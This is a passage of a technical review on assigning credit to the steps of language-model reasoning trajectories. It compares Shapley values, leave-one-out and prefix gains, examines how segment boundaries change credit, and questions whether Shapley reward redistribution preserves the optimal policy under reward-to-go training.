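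Training methods don't always distinguish Shapley values from leave-one-out scores. According to Zhang's survey, C3 and CCPO use leave-one-out for agents' turns. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents its credit as an approximation of the Shapley value, but its formula for each worker agent is the team's score minus the score with that agent masked, which is a leave-one-out score. Two workers who could each have done the job alone would both get no credit, and the shares need not add up to the team's score, so the axioms don't justify the formula.

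### Which answer a trainer would want

The equal split seems right for two necessary steps, because a trainer wants the model to keep producing both and wants their total credit to match the reward. Leave-one-out would also reinforce both, but it would give a chain of 20 necessary steps ten times the total credit of a chain of two for the same correct answer.

Redundant steps are harder to credit. If the model derives the answer and then repeats the derivation in other words, Shapley values give the repetition half of the credit. Repetition doesn't increase the total, so the model has no incentive to pad, but the division doesn't discourage padding either. Leave-one-out gives no credit to the repetition or to the original derivation. The prefix gain gives all the credit to the first derivation, which clearly makes it the best of the three for a trainer who wants shorter answers.

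*Giving Credit Where It's Due* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to discourage this kind of waste. In its method, RECAP, a language model labels each step's use of earlier steps as necessary support, helpful context or mere restatement. Credit flows backwards from the final answer along these links, mostly through support, partly through context, and not at all through restatement. RECAP then multiplies each step's credit by a factor based on its prefix gain, the change in the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Compared with GRPO, RECAP cut the reasoning tokens of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 8% to 31% on four mathematics benchmarks and raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points. RECAP changes several things at once, so we can't attribute all of these gains to its treatment of repetition, but withholding credit from restated steps evidently didn't hurt.

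A second derivation isn't always waste, though. Suppose two independent derivations are each correct with probability 0.8, and the model answers correctly if at least one of them is. One derivation gives a 0.8 chance of success and both give 0.96. The Shapley values are 0.48 each, while the prefix gains are 0.8 and 0.16. Again the prefix gain looks more useful for deciding whether the second derivation was worth writing, because the model gained 0.16 by continuing, and a trainer can weigh that against the number of extra tokens. The equal Shapley values reflect that the two derivations are equally good.

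### The objection from time

This preference for the prefix gain points to a general objection to the Shapley value, which also averages over orders that never happened, although the steps of a trajectory occur in only one. Yang and colleagues consider it an advantage that the value does not depend on the order. That is reasonable for a team of agents who could have spoken in a different order, but a step that uses the result of an earlier one had to come after it.

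Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, offer a way to take order into account. Their subject is prediction, where two inputs may carry the same information because one determines the other. Symmetry then forces an equal split, although one might prefer to credit only the cause. They drop symmetry, keep the other three axioms, and allow unequal weights on the orders:

$$\phi_i^{(w)}=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\Big[v\big(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(P_i^{\pi}\big)\Big]$$

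The weights w(π) add up to 1, and equal weights give back the ordinary Shapley value. Frye and colleagues then give zero weight to every order that puts a known cause after its effect. (Dropping symmetry doesn't quite guarantee this form by itself. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, cite a theorem of Weber's that also requires monotonicity: if adding players never lowers the value of a coalition, no player may get a negative share.)

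If the full time order is known, only that order has any weight, and each step's value is its prefix gain. Frye and colleagues applied this to a network that detects epileptic seizures from one second of brain activity, recorded in 178 steps. The time-ordered values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, because the later signal added little to what the network could detect from the earlier signal. The ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole recording. Both sets of values are accurate, because the later steps would have been informative without the earlier ones.

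The same pattern can occur in reasoning. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured prefix gains by restarting models 50 times from each step of their answers. They found two similar-looking passages that raised the possibility of an error. One left the model's chance of reaching the eventual answer unchanged, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94% by uncovering a sign error. But with Qwen3-1.7B in its "thinking" mode, 61% of responses were already more likely than not to end correctly from the first step onwards, so their later steps had less to gain. Du and colleagues note that a low gain can mean either that a step contributed nothing useful or that the answer was already secure. The prefix gain therefore has its own problem with redundancy, because it can undervalue later steps.

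A option between imposing the full order and ignoring order is to require only that each step come after the steps it depends on. If the second derivation restates the first, it depends on the first, so only one order is admissible, and the original gets 1 and the restatement 0. If the derivations are independent, both orders are admissible and each derivation gets half. This distinguishes copying from independent confirmation, which neither the prefix gain nor the ordinary Shapley value can do. The software package described in *shapr* (2025) already supports such partial orderings for prediction models. The orderings can include groups of inputs on an equal footing, and an agent's parallel tool calls might be treated as such a group.

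Joint effects are divided less well among steps that build on each other. Lee and colleagues state that when the order must respect dependencies, a joint effect goes entirely to the members of the set on which no other member depends. Suppose an agent looks up a price, looks up a quantity, and multiplies them, and the answer needs all three steps. The multiplication must come last, so it gets all the credit and the lookups get none, just as if the outcome reward were placed at the end of the trajectory. The ordinary Shapley value would give each step a third.

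This depends partly on how the coalition value treats missing steps. If they are left blank, an early lookup adds nothing until the multiplication is included. If the model writes the rest itself, the lookup already raises the chance of success and gets credit for that. Asymmetric values suit Frye and colleagues' setting for the same reason, since a cause there carries information about its effects before they are revealed. For trajectories, asymmetric values make sense when the model writes the rest, and much less sense when missing steps are left blank.

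Lee and colleagues also allow softer preferences, by giving each step a weight that makes it more likely to join late. If the second of two independent derivations has three times the weight of the first, it joins last three times out of four, so the first gets ¾ of the credit and the second ¼. If both steps are necessary, the same weights give ¾ to the second, because the step that joins last completes the pair and gets the credit. A trainer could use this to give duplicates little credit without penalising steps that complete something, although someone has to choose the weights.

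Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) make the same complaint in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They consider it a significant limitation that the results depend so heavily on what one claims to know about causes. Rozenfeld replies that leaving out causal knowledge doesn't avoid making a causal assumption. With two correlated inputs, for instance, averaging the values for the two possible causal directions gives the ordinary Shapley value for one standard choice of v, so the ordinary value implicitly gives both directions equal weight. In a trajectory the direction is rarely in doubt, because later text can't influence earlier text. But it is still uncertain which earlier steps a given step used, and if a language model labels them, the labels are only as accurate as its reading of the trajectory.

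### How much the axioms justify

Kumar and colleagues argue more broadly that the axioms guarantee less than people think. Their argument is about explaining predictions, but most of it also applies to dividing an outcome among the steps of a trajectory.

They mainly criticize additivity, quoting Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook description of it as "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" (symmetry and the null player axiom). To show how much depends on additivity, they describe a rule that gives null players nothing and divides the total equally among everyone else. Applied to the word problem, this rule gives each of the three segments about 0.27, regardless of how much each contributes. It still satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom, so a method that only filters out steps that contribute nothing can meet three of the four axioms. The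 Shapley value's sensitivity to the size of a contribution therefore comes entirely from additivity, the axiom with the least intuitive appeal.

One reply is that additivity can be replaced. Young showed in 1985 that the Shapley value is also the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (2008) gives a new proof. Strong monotonicity means that if a step contributes at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another, its share is at least as large in the first game. This is much easier to accept than additivity, and the equal-division rule violates it, because raising what segment 1 achieves alone would raise segment 3's share even though segment 3 contributes no more than before.

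Another objection to additivity is that adding two unrelated games has no clear meaning. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, partly answers this by showing that it is enough to apply the axioms to a game's own subgames, in which only some of the players count, and to sums and differences of these. Additivity is also useful in training. Rewards are often sums, for example of correctness and formatting scores, and coalition values are usually averages over random rollouts. It would be awkward if the result depended on whether one averaged before or after dividing the credit.

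The null player axiom may be too strict for training. *Null player neutrality in TU-games* (2026) describes results that weaken it. In one, by van den Brink and colleagues, the rules that remain are exactly the mixtures of equal division and the Shapley value. A trainer could have good reason to choose a mixture, since estimated Shapley values are noisy and the equal part gives some credit to useful steps that the estimate misses. RECAP similarly has a setting for how much of the advantage it spreads uniformly and how much it adjusts step by step.

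The converse of the axiom doesn't hold, so a step with a Shapley value of zero may still matter. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact values can be zero for inputs that are relevant to a prediction and nonzero for inputs that are irrelevant. In a trajectory, this can happen when a step helps or hurts depending on which other steps are present. Suppose a model first recalls a rule of thumb and then an exact formula. Its chance of success is 0.2 with neither, 0.5 with the rule alone, 1.0 with the formula alone, and 0.7 with both, because the rule sometimes misleads it. The rule adds 0.3 if it is added first and subtracts 0.3 if it is added last, so its Shapley value is zero. Training on that value would neither encourage nor discourage the rule, although the model would do better without it. The prefix gain overstates the rule's value even more, at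 0.3, because the rule came first.

Mohammadi's *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* reports a real case of such reversals, in which a language model was asked to choose between two flights. Mohammadi added the word "only" before the price of the cheaper flight in 1,024 differently worded versions of the same question. The word made the model Muse Glimmer more likely to choose the cheaper flight in 347 versions and less likely in 429, and had no effect in the other 248, so a single average conceals most of the variation.

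Efficiency also draws criticism. *Feature Importance* (2023) asks why importance should add up when inputs interact, and what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that the constraint can distort importance when variables are correlated. These objections have force against explanations, since an explanation need not be a list of numbers with a fixed sum. Reward redistribution does require such a list, because the trainer has one reward to distribute. The shares are in units of that reward, so a share of 0.3 means 0.3 points.

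The most serious criticism is that the axioms take the game as given. Kumar and colleagues show that the Shapley value can reveal little in some games, using a model that multiplies independent inputs, each with an average of zero. Every input gets an equal share of the output, whatever its size, because the product is zero on average until all the inputs are known. The same happens with a chain of necessary steps. Suppose a solution needs a difficult insight and a correctly copied number. If a blank replaces whatever is missing, the model gets half the credit for the insight and half for copying the number.

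Suppose instead that the model redraws the missing steps, and that it finds the insight in 10% of attempts and, independently, copies the number correctly in 95%. The coalition values are then 0.095 with neither step held fixed, 0.95 with only the insight, 0.10 with only the copying, and 1 with both. The insight gets about 0.88 and the copying about 0.03. Both divisions satisfy all four axioms, so computing Shapley values doesn't by itself show that a method is fair.

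Kumar and colleagues also doubt that people want blame to be shared in this way. They discuss a kind of beetle that grows long wings at a certain temperature if it has either of two mutations. When a beetle has both, the temperature was necessary but neither mutation was, and philosophers of explanation would cite the temperature. They argue that dividing the result among all three conflicts with that view. But if the outcome counts as 1 when the temperature and at least one mutation are present, and 0 otherwise, the Shapley values are ⅔ for the temperature and ⅙ for each mutation, so the temperature still ranks first. Which division people find natural also matters little for training, because one can train models with different divisions and compare how well they do.

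### Reporting interactions alongside the shares

Both of the extreme cases above gave the steps ½ and ½, although a trainer would want to treat the two cases differently. The simplest remedy is to also report the joint effect, which is 1 for two necessary steps and −1 for two redundant ones. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) does this for neural networks by breaking an output score into the joint effects of sets of inputs.

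Estimating the joint effect of every set of steps is difficult because a trajectory of 20 steps has more than a million possible sets, and the estimates for large sets are very noisy. The joint effect of k steps is calculated by adding and subtracting 2ᵏ coalition values. If each value has an independent standard error of 0.05, the standard error of the joint effect is about 0.14 for three steps and 1.6 for ten, so the ten-step estimate is useless for an outcome between 0 and 1.

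Interaction indices summarise the joint effects for pairs. The Shapley interaction index of steps i and j averages how much the presence of one changes the contribution of the other:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\Big[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\Big]$$

A positive index means the steps mostly help each other, and a negative index means they mostly duplicate or interfere with each other. In the word problem, the index is 0.4 for the equation and the solution, 0.2 for the solution and the check, and 0 for the equation and the check. Twenty segments have 190 pairs, which is manageable. A training algorithm needs one number per step, so it can't use the indices directly, but a trainer could use them to find redundant pairs and reduce the credit of the later step.

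It takes less computation to report, beside a step's Shapley value, what the step adds when it joins first and when it joins last. Each of two necessary steps adds 0 when it joins first and 1 when it joins last, while each of two redundant steps adds 1 first and 0 last. The rule of thumb adds 0.3 first and −0.3 last, which shows a harm that is not visible in its Shapley value of zero.

Mohammadi reports all three numbers for each piece of a prompt. Removing a single price or travel time from the complete flight question changed the answer by several times its Shapley value, because the Shapley value also averages over versions with most of the other words missing, where a lone price means little. The gap was even larger for a sentence telling the model that it was a consumer. With Gemma 4 12B, the sentence lowered the probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to nearly one half,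 yet it received only about 1% of the credit. It worked mainly by changing how the model responded to the rest of the prompt.

When no joint effect involves more than two steps, a step's Shapley value is exactly the average of its first and last contributions. The equation in the word problem adds 0.2 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes last, and its Shapley value is 0.4. Computing these averages for 20 segments requires only 42 coalition values. If the averages don't add up to v(N) − v(∅), some joint effects must involve more than two steps. A correct sum doesn't rule out such effects, because positive and negative ones can cancel. The shortcut fails badly on long chains of reasoning. In a proof with 20 necessary steps, the averages add up to 10 instead of 1.

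## How the cut into segments changes the credit

The Shapley value divides each joint effect equally among the segments that produce it, and the trainer chooses where each segment begins and ends. If the trainer cuts one step into two segments, that step counts as two players, and its total credit can change even though the text and the outcome stay the same.

### Counting the orders again

Suppose an answer needs three steps, A, B and C. It is worth 1 with all three and 0 if any is missing. In each order, the step that joins last completes the answer and gets the whole 1. Each step comes last in two of the six orders, so its average credit is 1/3.

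Now suppose the model writes step A as two sentences, and the answer needs both. With four players there are 24 orders, and each player comes last in six of them, so each gets 1/4. Step A now gets 1/2 in total, while B and C each drop from 1/3 to 1/4, even though the only difference could be a full stop in place of a semicolon.

Cutting a step can also lower its total share. Suppose the model derives the answer in two ways, D and E, and either derivation is enough. Whichever joins first gets all the credit, so each averages 1/2. If the trainer cuts D into two halves that work only together, E gets all the credit when it joins first or between the halves, which happens in four of the six orders. In the other two, both halves join before E, and the second half to join gets the credit. E therefore averages 2/3, and each half of D averages 1/6, for a total of 1/3.

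If the model instead states D twice in full, there are three players, each of which is enough alone. Each comes first in two of the six orders and gets 1/3, so the two statements of D get 2/3 together. E still gets only 1/3 if the restatement can join only after the original and the remaining orders count equally. Three orders remain, and the original comes first in two of them, so it gets 2/3 and the restatement gets nothing.

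### Why only some joint effects matter

Take a joint effect d that belongs to a set of t players, including both pieces of a divided step. Each player gets d/t, so the two pieces get 2d/t. Before the cut, the set had one player fewer and the step got d/(t−1). The cut changes the step's share by

$$\frac{2d}{t}-\frac{d}{t-1}=\frac{(t-2)\,d}{t\,(t-1)}$$

When t is 2, the set contains only the two pieces, and together they receive exactly what the whole step had. A joint effect that includes only one of the pieces doesn't change the step's total either, because that piece takes the step's place. The total can therefore change only through joint effects that include both pieces and at least one other segment, and it rises if such an effect is positive and falls if it is negative.

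| Change | Joint effect of both pieces with all the other steps | Players in the set | Change in share | Share before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut one of three necessary steps in two | +1 | 4 | +1/6 | 1/3 → 1/2 |
| Cut one of two sufficient derivations into necessary halves | −1 | 3 | −1/6 | 1/2 → 1/3 |
| State one of two sufficient derivations twice | +1 | 3 | +1/6 | 1/2 → 2/3 |

(The joint effect in the last row is positive because the three statements are worth 1 each alone and each pair has a joint effect of −1, so it takes another +1 to bring the total back to 1.)

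The same rule applies to the word problem, where the equation had a Shapley value of 0.4, the solving step 0.3 and the check 0.1. Suppose the equation consists of two sentences, one naming the unknown and one relating it to the given numbers, and neither helps without the other. These sentences keep the 0.2 that the equation achieves alone, but they now get two thirds, instead of half, of the additional 0.4 that requires both the equation and the solving step. The equation's total rises to about 0.47, the solving step falls to about 0.23, and the check stays at 0.1.

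Separating filler from a step doesn't change the step's credit, because filler is a null player, but cutting a necessary step into many necessary pieces changes its credit a lot. If every token of a solution is necessary, token-level Shapley values give each step credit in proportion to its length, so a 40-token step gets four times as much as a 10-token step. This would be hard to defend as a measure of importance, since both steps are equally necessary.

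Prefix gains avoid this problem. The change in expected outcome between the start and end of a step is the same whether or not there is a boundary in the middle, so the gains of the pieces add up to the gain of the whole step.

The results of Li and colleagues' counterfactual procedure depend much more on how the trajectory is cut. When applied to text, the procedure gave the harmless opening of the refund conversation 0.35 of the blame, as much as the decision to pay. If the opening has four sentences and each is a segment, the procedure divides the same total of 0.7 equally among five segments. The opening then gets 0.56 and the decision 0.14, so an opening with more sentences gets more of the blame.

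### Results from data valuation

Researchers have analysed the same problem in payments for training data, because people can make money from it there. In data valuation, the players are training examples or the people who supply them, and the value of a coalition is the performance of a model trained on its data. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, consider a provider who divides a dataset among several false names. If a model needs the data of two providers, each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one of them registers as two people and the model needs both parts of that provider's data, the provider collects 2/3.

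This example is already most of the proof of their impossibility theorem. No payment rule can give every registered name its exact Shapley value and also guarantee that no provider gains by registering under more names. The conflict remains even if more data never hurts and every coalition is worth either 0 or 1. Burnat and Davidson also calculate the size of the gain. When n players are all necessary and one of them splits into k necessary parts, that player's total grows by a factor of

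$$\frac{nk}{n+k-1}$$

With n = 3 and k = 2, the factor is 1.5, which matches the rise from 1/3 to 1/2 above. With k = 8, the factor is 2.4 and the step's share rises to 0.8.

The Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value, gives every coalition equal weight. Under this rule, a provider in Burnat and Davidson's two-provider example gains nothing by splitting into two names and loses by splitting into three or more. However, Banzhaf values don't generally add up to the total. Three necessary steps get 1/4 each, which leaves a quarter of the reward undistributed. Scaling the values up to the full reward gives each step 1/3, but if one step is split in two, each of the four players gets 1/4, so splitting again raises that step's combined credit.

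Burnat and Davidson propose grouping suspiciously similar data and treating each group as one player, represented by a standard version of its contents. In tests on synthetic classification tasks, providers who submitted duplicates or near-duplicates under several names were paid 1.74 times what they would have earned honestly under ordinary Shapley values, and 0.96 times with grouping. Grouping by similarity can't catch a provider who divides a dataset into parts with nothing in common, so detecting that requires other evidence, such as links between accounts. The same limit would apply to a trajectory. Software could recognise a derivation that the model states twice, but it could miss a step split into two necessary halves, because the halves needn't resemble each other.

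A trajectory has no provider to collect the extra payment, and its total credit is fixed, so the incentive problem is weaker. However, the division still determines which parts of the text training reinforces. One way to limit the problem is to group the segments first and use the Owen value, which gives each group the same total however it is cut internally, but someone still has to choose the groups.

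*Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) proves a related result about interchangeable training examples. Suppose a cluster of n examples adds a fixed amount u to a model's performance if at least one of them is present. An example contributes u if it is the first of its cluster to join, and nothing otherwise. Each is equally likely to be first, so each has a Shapley value of u/n. The cluster's total is u, however many examples it contains. In the example above, restating D raised D's total only because E belonged to the same cluster, so the two statements of D held two of the cluster's three places.

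Brajovic and colleagues show that these small shares can mislead someone who wants to delete data with little loss of accuracy. In a constructed dataset with clusters of three, two, two and one examples, deleting the examples with the lowest Shapley values removed the whole largest cluster first. Accuracy fell sharply when the last example in that cluster was deleted, although other clusters still had spare copies. A trainer who shortened trajectories by dropping low-credit segments could make the same mistake. If a solution states an essential fact four times, each statement gets a quarter of its value, and the trainer might delete all four.

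### Where the boundaries come from

Cao and colleagues choose the cut according to the length of the response. For very short responses, every token is a player. For medium-length ones, a parser arranges the text into a tree of nested grammatical phrases, and tokens that share a branch form one player. For long ones, each sentence is a player, and standard software finds the sentence boundaries. They treat the choice of cut as a setting that trades detail against the amount of computation. The phrase method also requires choosing whether to cut the tree nearer its root or nearer its leaves.

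Other methods use the model's own uncertainty to place the boundaries. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang et al., 2025) starts a new segment wherever the entropy of the model's next-token prediction exceeds a threshold. Entropy is high when many tokens are plausible. The idea is that the rest of a phrase is fairly predictable once it has begun, but the start of the next phrase is not. The method measures entropy with the model as it was before reinforcement learning, so the same text always gets the same boundaries.

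Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning*, compare four ways of finding reasoning steps:

- cutting at line breaks
- telling the model to label its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and cutting at the labels
- starting a new segment after a fixed number of improbable tokens
- cutting at the tokens with the highest entropy in the response

They prefer the last method, and find that high-entropy tokens coincide with large jumps in the estimated state value more often than chance. But they place boundaries at the top 30% of tokens by entropy, so segments average about three tokens, which is hardly a reasoning step in the usual sense. The boundaries also depend on the model being trained, so the same text can be cut differently later in training.

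An agent's trajectory already has boundaries, because the software that runs the agent records each turn and tool call separately. Where these boundaries fall also affects the credit. For example, the agent that has to look up a price and a quantity and multiply them could take each action in its own turn, and the two lookups would then get 2/3 of the credit between them. If the agent makes both lookups in one turn, that turn gets 1/2. Using tool calls as players would give the lookups the same credit in both cases, but the credit would still change if the agent fetched both numbers with a single call.

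### How much the cut matters in training

Cao and colleagues compared two cuts by training Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts, once with tokens as players and once with phrases. On their hardware, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens and 7 with phrases, and the reward rose to a similar level in both cases.

This is decent evidence that the coarser cut saves a lot of computing time without an obvious loss of reward on short summaries, but it is weak evidence about how sensitive the credit is to the cut. Each version had only one run, because the token-level version took too much computation to repeat, so chance could have hidden a moderate difference. Cao and colleagues also compared only the rewards, not the credit each part of a summary received. The two cuts may have ranked the parts similarly, or they may have ranked them quite differently,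 with training working about as well under either ranking.

Yin and colleagues tested a wider range of cuts, but used a learned reward for each segment instead of Shapley values. They trained the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi3-mini with each of four units of credit and tested it on two sets of open-ended requests, and another language model judged the answers. Their "sentences" also end at commas and colons, so many are clauses.

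| Unit that receives credit | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length (%) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 27.05 | 31.3 |
| Sentence | 25.56 | 32.8 |
| High-entropy segment | 31.05 | 34.0 |
| Token | 27.82 | 27.2 |

Finer credit wasn't consistently better. Assigning credit to tokens did worse than assigning it to whole responses on Arena-Hard, and assigning it to sentences did worse than assigning it to whole responses on AlpacaEval. The lowest entropy threshold tested, which produced the shortest segments, gave weaker results than thresholds that produced segments of about 10 to 22 tokens.

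In one example, a response repeated the same sentence several times. The segment-level reward model gave every repetition a low reward, while the token-level model gave some of the repeated tokens high rewards. So the cut can change the credit for identical text, at least when a model has to learn the rewards. But each unit of credit required its own reward model, so the differences in the table may reflect how well those models learned as well as how they distributed credit. Other choices also affect the scores. When Yin and colleagues stopped normalising segment rewards by position in the response, the AlpacaEval result fell from 31.05% to 19.64%, a bigger drop than any difference between cuts.

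Gao and colleagues kept the training method the same and changed only how they found the segment boundaries. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on geometry problems from the Geo3K dataset. Before training, it solved 42.60% of the dataset's test problems.

| Boundaries | Geo3K (%) | LogicVista (%) | MathVerse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line breaks | 41.60 | 46.09 | 42.13 |
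| "Step" labels | 41.60 | 48.10 | 42.77 |
| Improbable tokens | 44.43 | 44.97 | 41.62 |
| High-entropy tokens | 52.75 | 47.30 | 45.81 |

Accuracy on Geo3K varied by 11 percentage points depending on the choice of boundaries, and two of the methods left the model slightly worse than before training. The gap was much smaller elsewhere, and "Step" labels did best on LogicVista, a test of visual logic. On four broader benchmarks, the four methods' averages were within about one point of each other. Accuracy on Geo3K also rose as the share of tokens used as boundaries increased from 10% to 30%, then fell.

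These results come from a learned critic, which forecasts the outcome at each boundary, so the shifts in Shapley shares derived above cannot explain them. The cut affects this method in other ways. For example, the influence of later prediction errors on a segment's credit shrinks by 1% for every segment in between, so finer cuts weaken the effect of a late success or failure on early text. The table also gives only one figure per method, with no spread across repeated runs.

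Both studies therefore make it plausible that segment boundaries matter in training, but neither measures how much they change Shapley credit. A fairly simple direct test would be to compute Shapley values for the same finished trajectories under a fine and a coarse cut, add up the fine values within each coarse segment, and compare how the two cuts rank those segments. Training several models under each cut would then show whether any differences in ranking affect what the models learn.

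## Whether redistribution keeps the same best policy

A trainer who replaces the final reward with Shapley values wants the model to learn the same task faster. Cao and colleagues prove that SCAR leaves the best policy unchanged, and their theorem is correct for the total reward of a trajectory. But most training algorithms score a step using only the rewards from that step onwards, and then a Shapley division can give the worse of two actions the higher score.

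### The theorem

SCAR can mix Shapley rewards with the original final reward. The reward at token t is

$$R_t(\alpha)=R_t^{\mathrm{KL}}+\alpha R_t^{\mathrm{shap}}+(1-\alpha)R_t^{\mathrm{final}}$$

The first term is the small penalty for moving away from the starting model. The second is a segment's Shapley value, given at the segment's last token. The third is the outcome reward r, given at the end of the response. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary training, and setting α = 1 replaces the final reward completely with the Shapley values.

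The theorem states that a policy is optimal for the redistributed rewards exactly when it is optimal for the original ones. To prove it, Cao and colleagues add up the rewards in a trajectory. The Shapley values sum to r by efficiency, so the mixture adds αr + (1−α)r = r to the penalties. Each trajectory therefore has the same total reward as before, so each policy has the same average reward and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

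Redistribution is guaranteed to keep the same best policy only if rewards aren't discounted, that is, if they don't lose value with delay. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 at step 100 is worth about 0.37 at step 1, so a policy could score higher just by earning more of its credit early. Cao and colleagues don't discount rewards in any of their three tasks.

SCAR also helps keep the best policy the same by setting the value of the empty coalition to zero. If it used the reward model's score b for a blank response instead, the shares would sum to r − b. Subtracting b would not change the best policy if b were the same for every response to a prompt. But SCAR replaces missing text with blanks, so b could vary with the length of the response, and training would then favour some lengths over others.

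### What potential-based shaping would add

The proof appeals to potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. This method gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from s to s', where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, the added rewards from any state s to the end of the trajectory sum to Φ(end) − Φ(s). If the final potential is zero, that leaves −Φ(s), whatever the agent does next. Shaping therefore can't change which action is better in a given state, even if the potentials are badly chosen.

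This is a stronger guarantee than equal totals, because it also covers algorithms that use only later rewards. Cao and colleagues write that they need to show that SCAR's change to the reward has this form, but they show only that the totals are equal and never construct a potential.

In general, no potential function produces the Shapley rewards, because a state has the same potential whatever happens later, whereas a segment's Shapley value can depend on segments that the model hasn't written yet. For the same reason, Shapley rewards don't fit the usual definition of a decision process, in which the reward at each step is a function of the current state and action. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025), by a co-author of SCAR, uses this definition but still repeats the theorem unchanged.

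### An example where training goes wrong

Suppose an agent can prepare a query and then run it. Preparing is free, running costs 0.6, and running a prepared query earns 1. Let v(S) be the return when the agent takes only the actions in S. (This example and the calculations based on it are new derivations, not results from the literature.)

| Actions taken | Return | Shapley value of preparing | Shapley value of running |
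|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prepare only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run only | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

In the last row, running adds −0.6 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins after preparing, for an average of −0.1. Preparing adds 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins after running, for an average of 0.5.

The agent should run a query it has prepared, because the total reward is then 0.4 instead of 0. But most policy-gradient methods evaluate an action by its reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. Here that is −0.1 for running and 0 for stopping, so training makes running less likely. Training also makes running less likely when the agent hasn't prepared the query, which is correct. The agent therefore learns never to run a query, and earns 0. The theorem still holds, since preparing and running the query has the highest total under either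 set of rewards, but training moves the agent away from that policy.

Reward-to-go ignores earlier rewards, which is normally harmless because an action can't change a reward that the agent has already received. Including them would only add noise. But the trainer calculates Shapley values after the trajectory ends and then assigns them to earlier steps. Preparing receives 0.5 if the agent then runs the query and 0 if it doesn't. Running the query therefore raises the reward for preparing by 0.5, and reward-to-go leaves out this benefit. A potential function can't produce these rewards either, because preparing leads to one state with one potential, while the reward for preparing takes two values.

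SCAR trains with PPO, which compares later rewards with an estimate of the current state's value. That doesn't fix the problem, because the estimate is the same whether the agent runs the query or stops.

### How much of the final reward to keep

Keeping part of the original final reward helps. When the agent runs a prepared query, its reward-to-go is

$$\alpha(-0.1)+(1-\alpha)(0.4)=0.4-0.5\alpha$$

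Stopping still gives 0, so training favours running only if α is below 0.8. Cao and colleagues used α = 0.8 for film reviews and instruction following, and α = 1.0 for summaries. In the example, training would favour neither running nor stopping at α = 0.8, and would favour stopping at α = 1.0.

The match with 0.8 is a coincidence, because the threshold depends on the cost of running. If running costs c, its Shapley value after preparing is 0.5 − c, and α must be below 2(1−c):

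| Cost of running | True gain from running a prepared query | Shapley value of running | Settings that favour running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | any α |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 | α below 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.2 | α below 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.4 | α below 0.2 |

No α above zero keeps the same best policy for every cost below 1, so a trainer can't rely on a single positive value for every task.

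### Which steps are affected

The error comes from joint effects. If t segments produce a joint effect d, each gets d/t, and the reward-to-go of the k-th segment in the text includes only the shares from that segment onwards:

$$\frac{t-k+1}{t}\,d$$

The earliest segment's reward-to-go includes the full joint effect, but the last segment's includes only 1/t of it. In a proof with 20 necessary steps, leaving out the last step loses the whole reward of 1, yet that step's reward-to-go is only 0.05. If writing it incurs a penalty of more than 0.05, such as SCAR's penalty for straying from the starting model, training favours stopping one step short.

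Redundant steps cause the opposite problem. If a model derives the right answer a second time, the repetition gets half the credit, while stopping would earn nothing more. The total reward stays the same because the first derivation's share falls from 1 to ½, but reward-to-go excludes that earlier loss and so encourages padding.

If there are no joint effects, a segment's Shapley value doesn't depend on later segments, and reward-to-go is accurate. The sentiment of a film review may come fairly close to this, since each phrase makes the text somewhat more positive or negative by itself. That could help explain why SCAR reached higher rewards than ordinary training in its own experiments despite the gap in the proof. Joint effects are much stronger in a chain of reasoning.

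### Two repairs that remove the Shapley division

Judging every action by the sum of all rewards in the trajectory, including earlier ones, removes the bias. Running a prepared query then gets 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, which is correct. But the sum is always the outcome reward, so every token gets the same signal as in ordinary training, and the Shapley values make no difference.

Another way is to recalculate the division whenever a step arrives, and to reward that step with its own share plus any change in the earlier shares. After the agent prepares, the total and preparing's share are both 0. When it runs the query, preparing's share rises by 0.5 and running's share is −0.1, so the reward at that step is again 0.4.

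In general, the reward at each step is its prefix gain. Prefix gains come from a potential, which is the coalition value of the text so far. The potential is set to zero at the end, where the outcome reward takes its place. Prefix gains therefore keep the preference between actions in every state. But once each step's reward accounts for its effect on the other steps, none of the Shapley division remains.

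### Averaging the counterfactual credit

Li and colleagues take a different approach and define the reward as an average. If φ with index t is the counterfactual Shapley value of step t, the reward for action x in state s is

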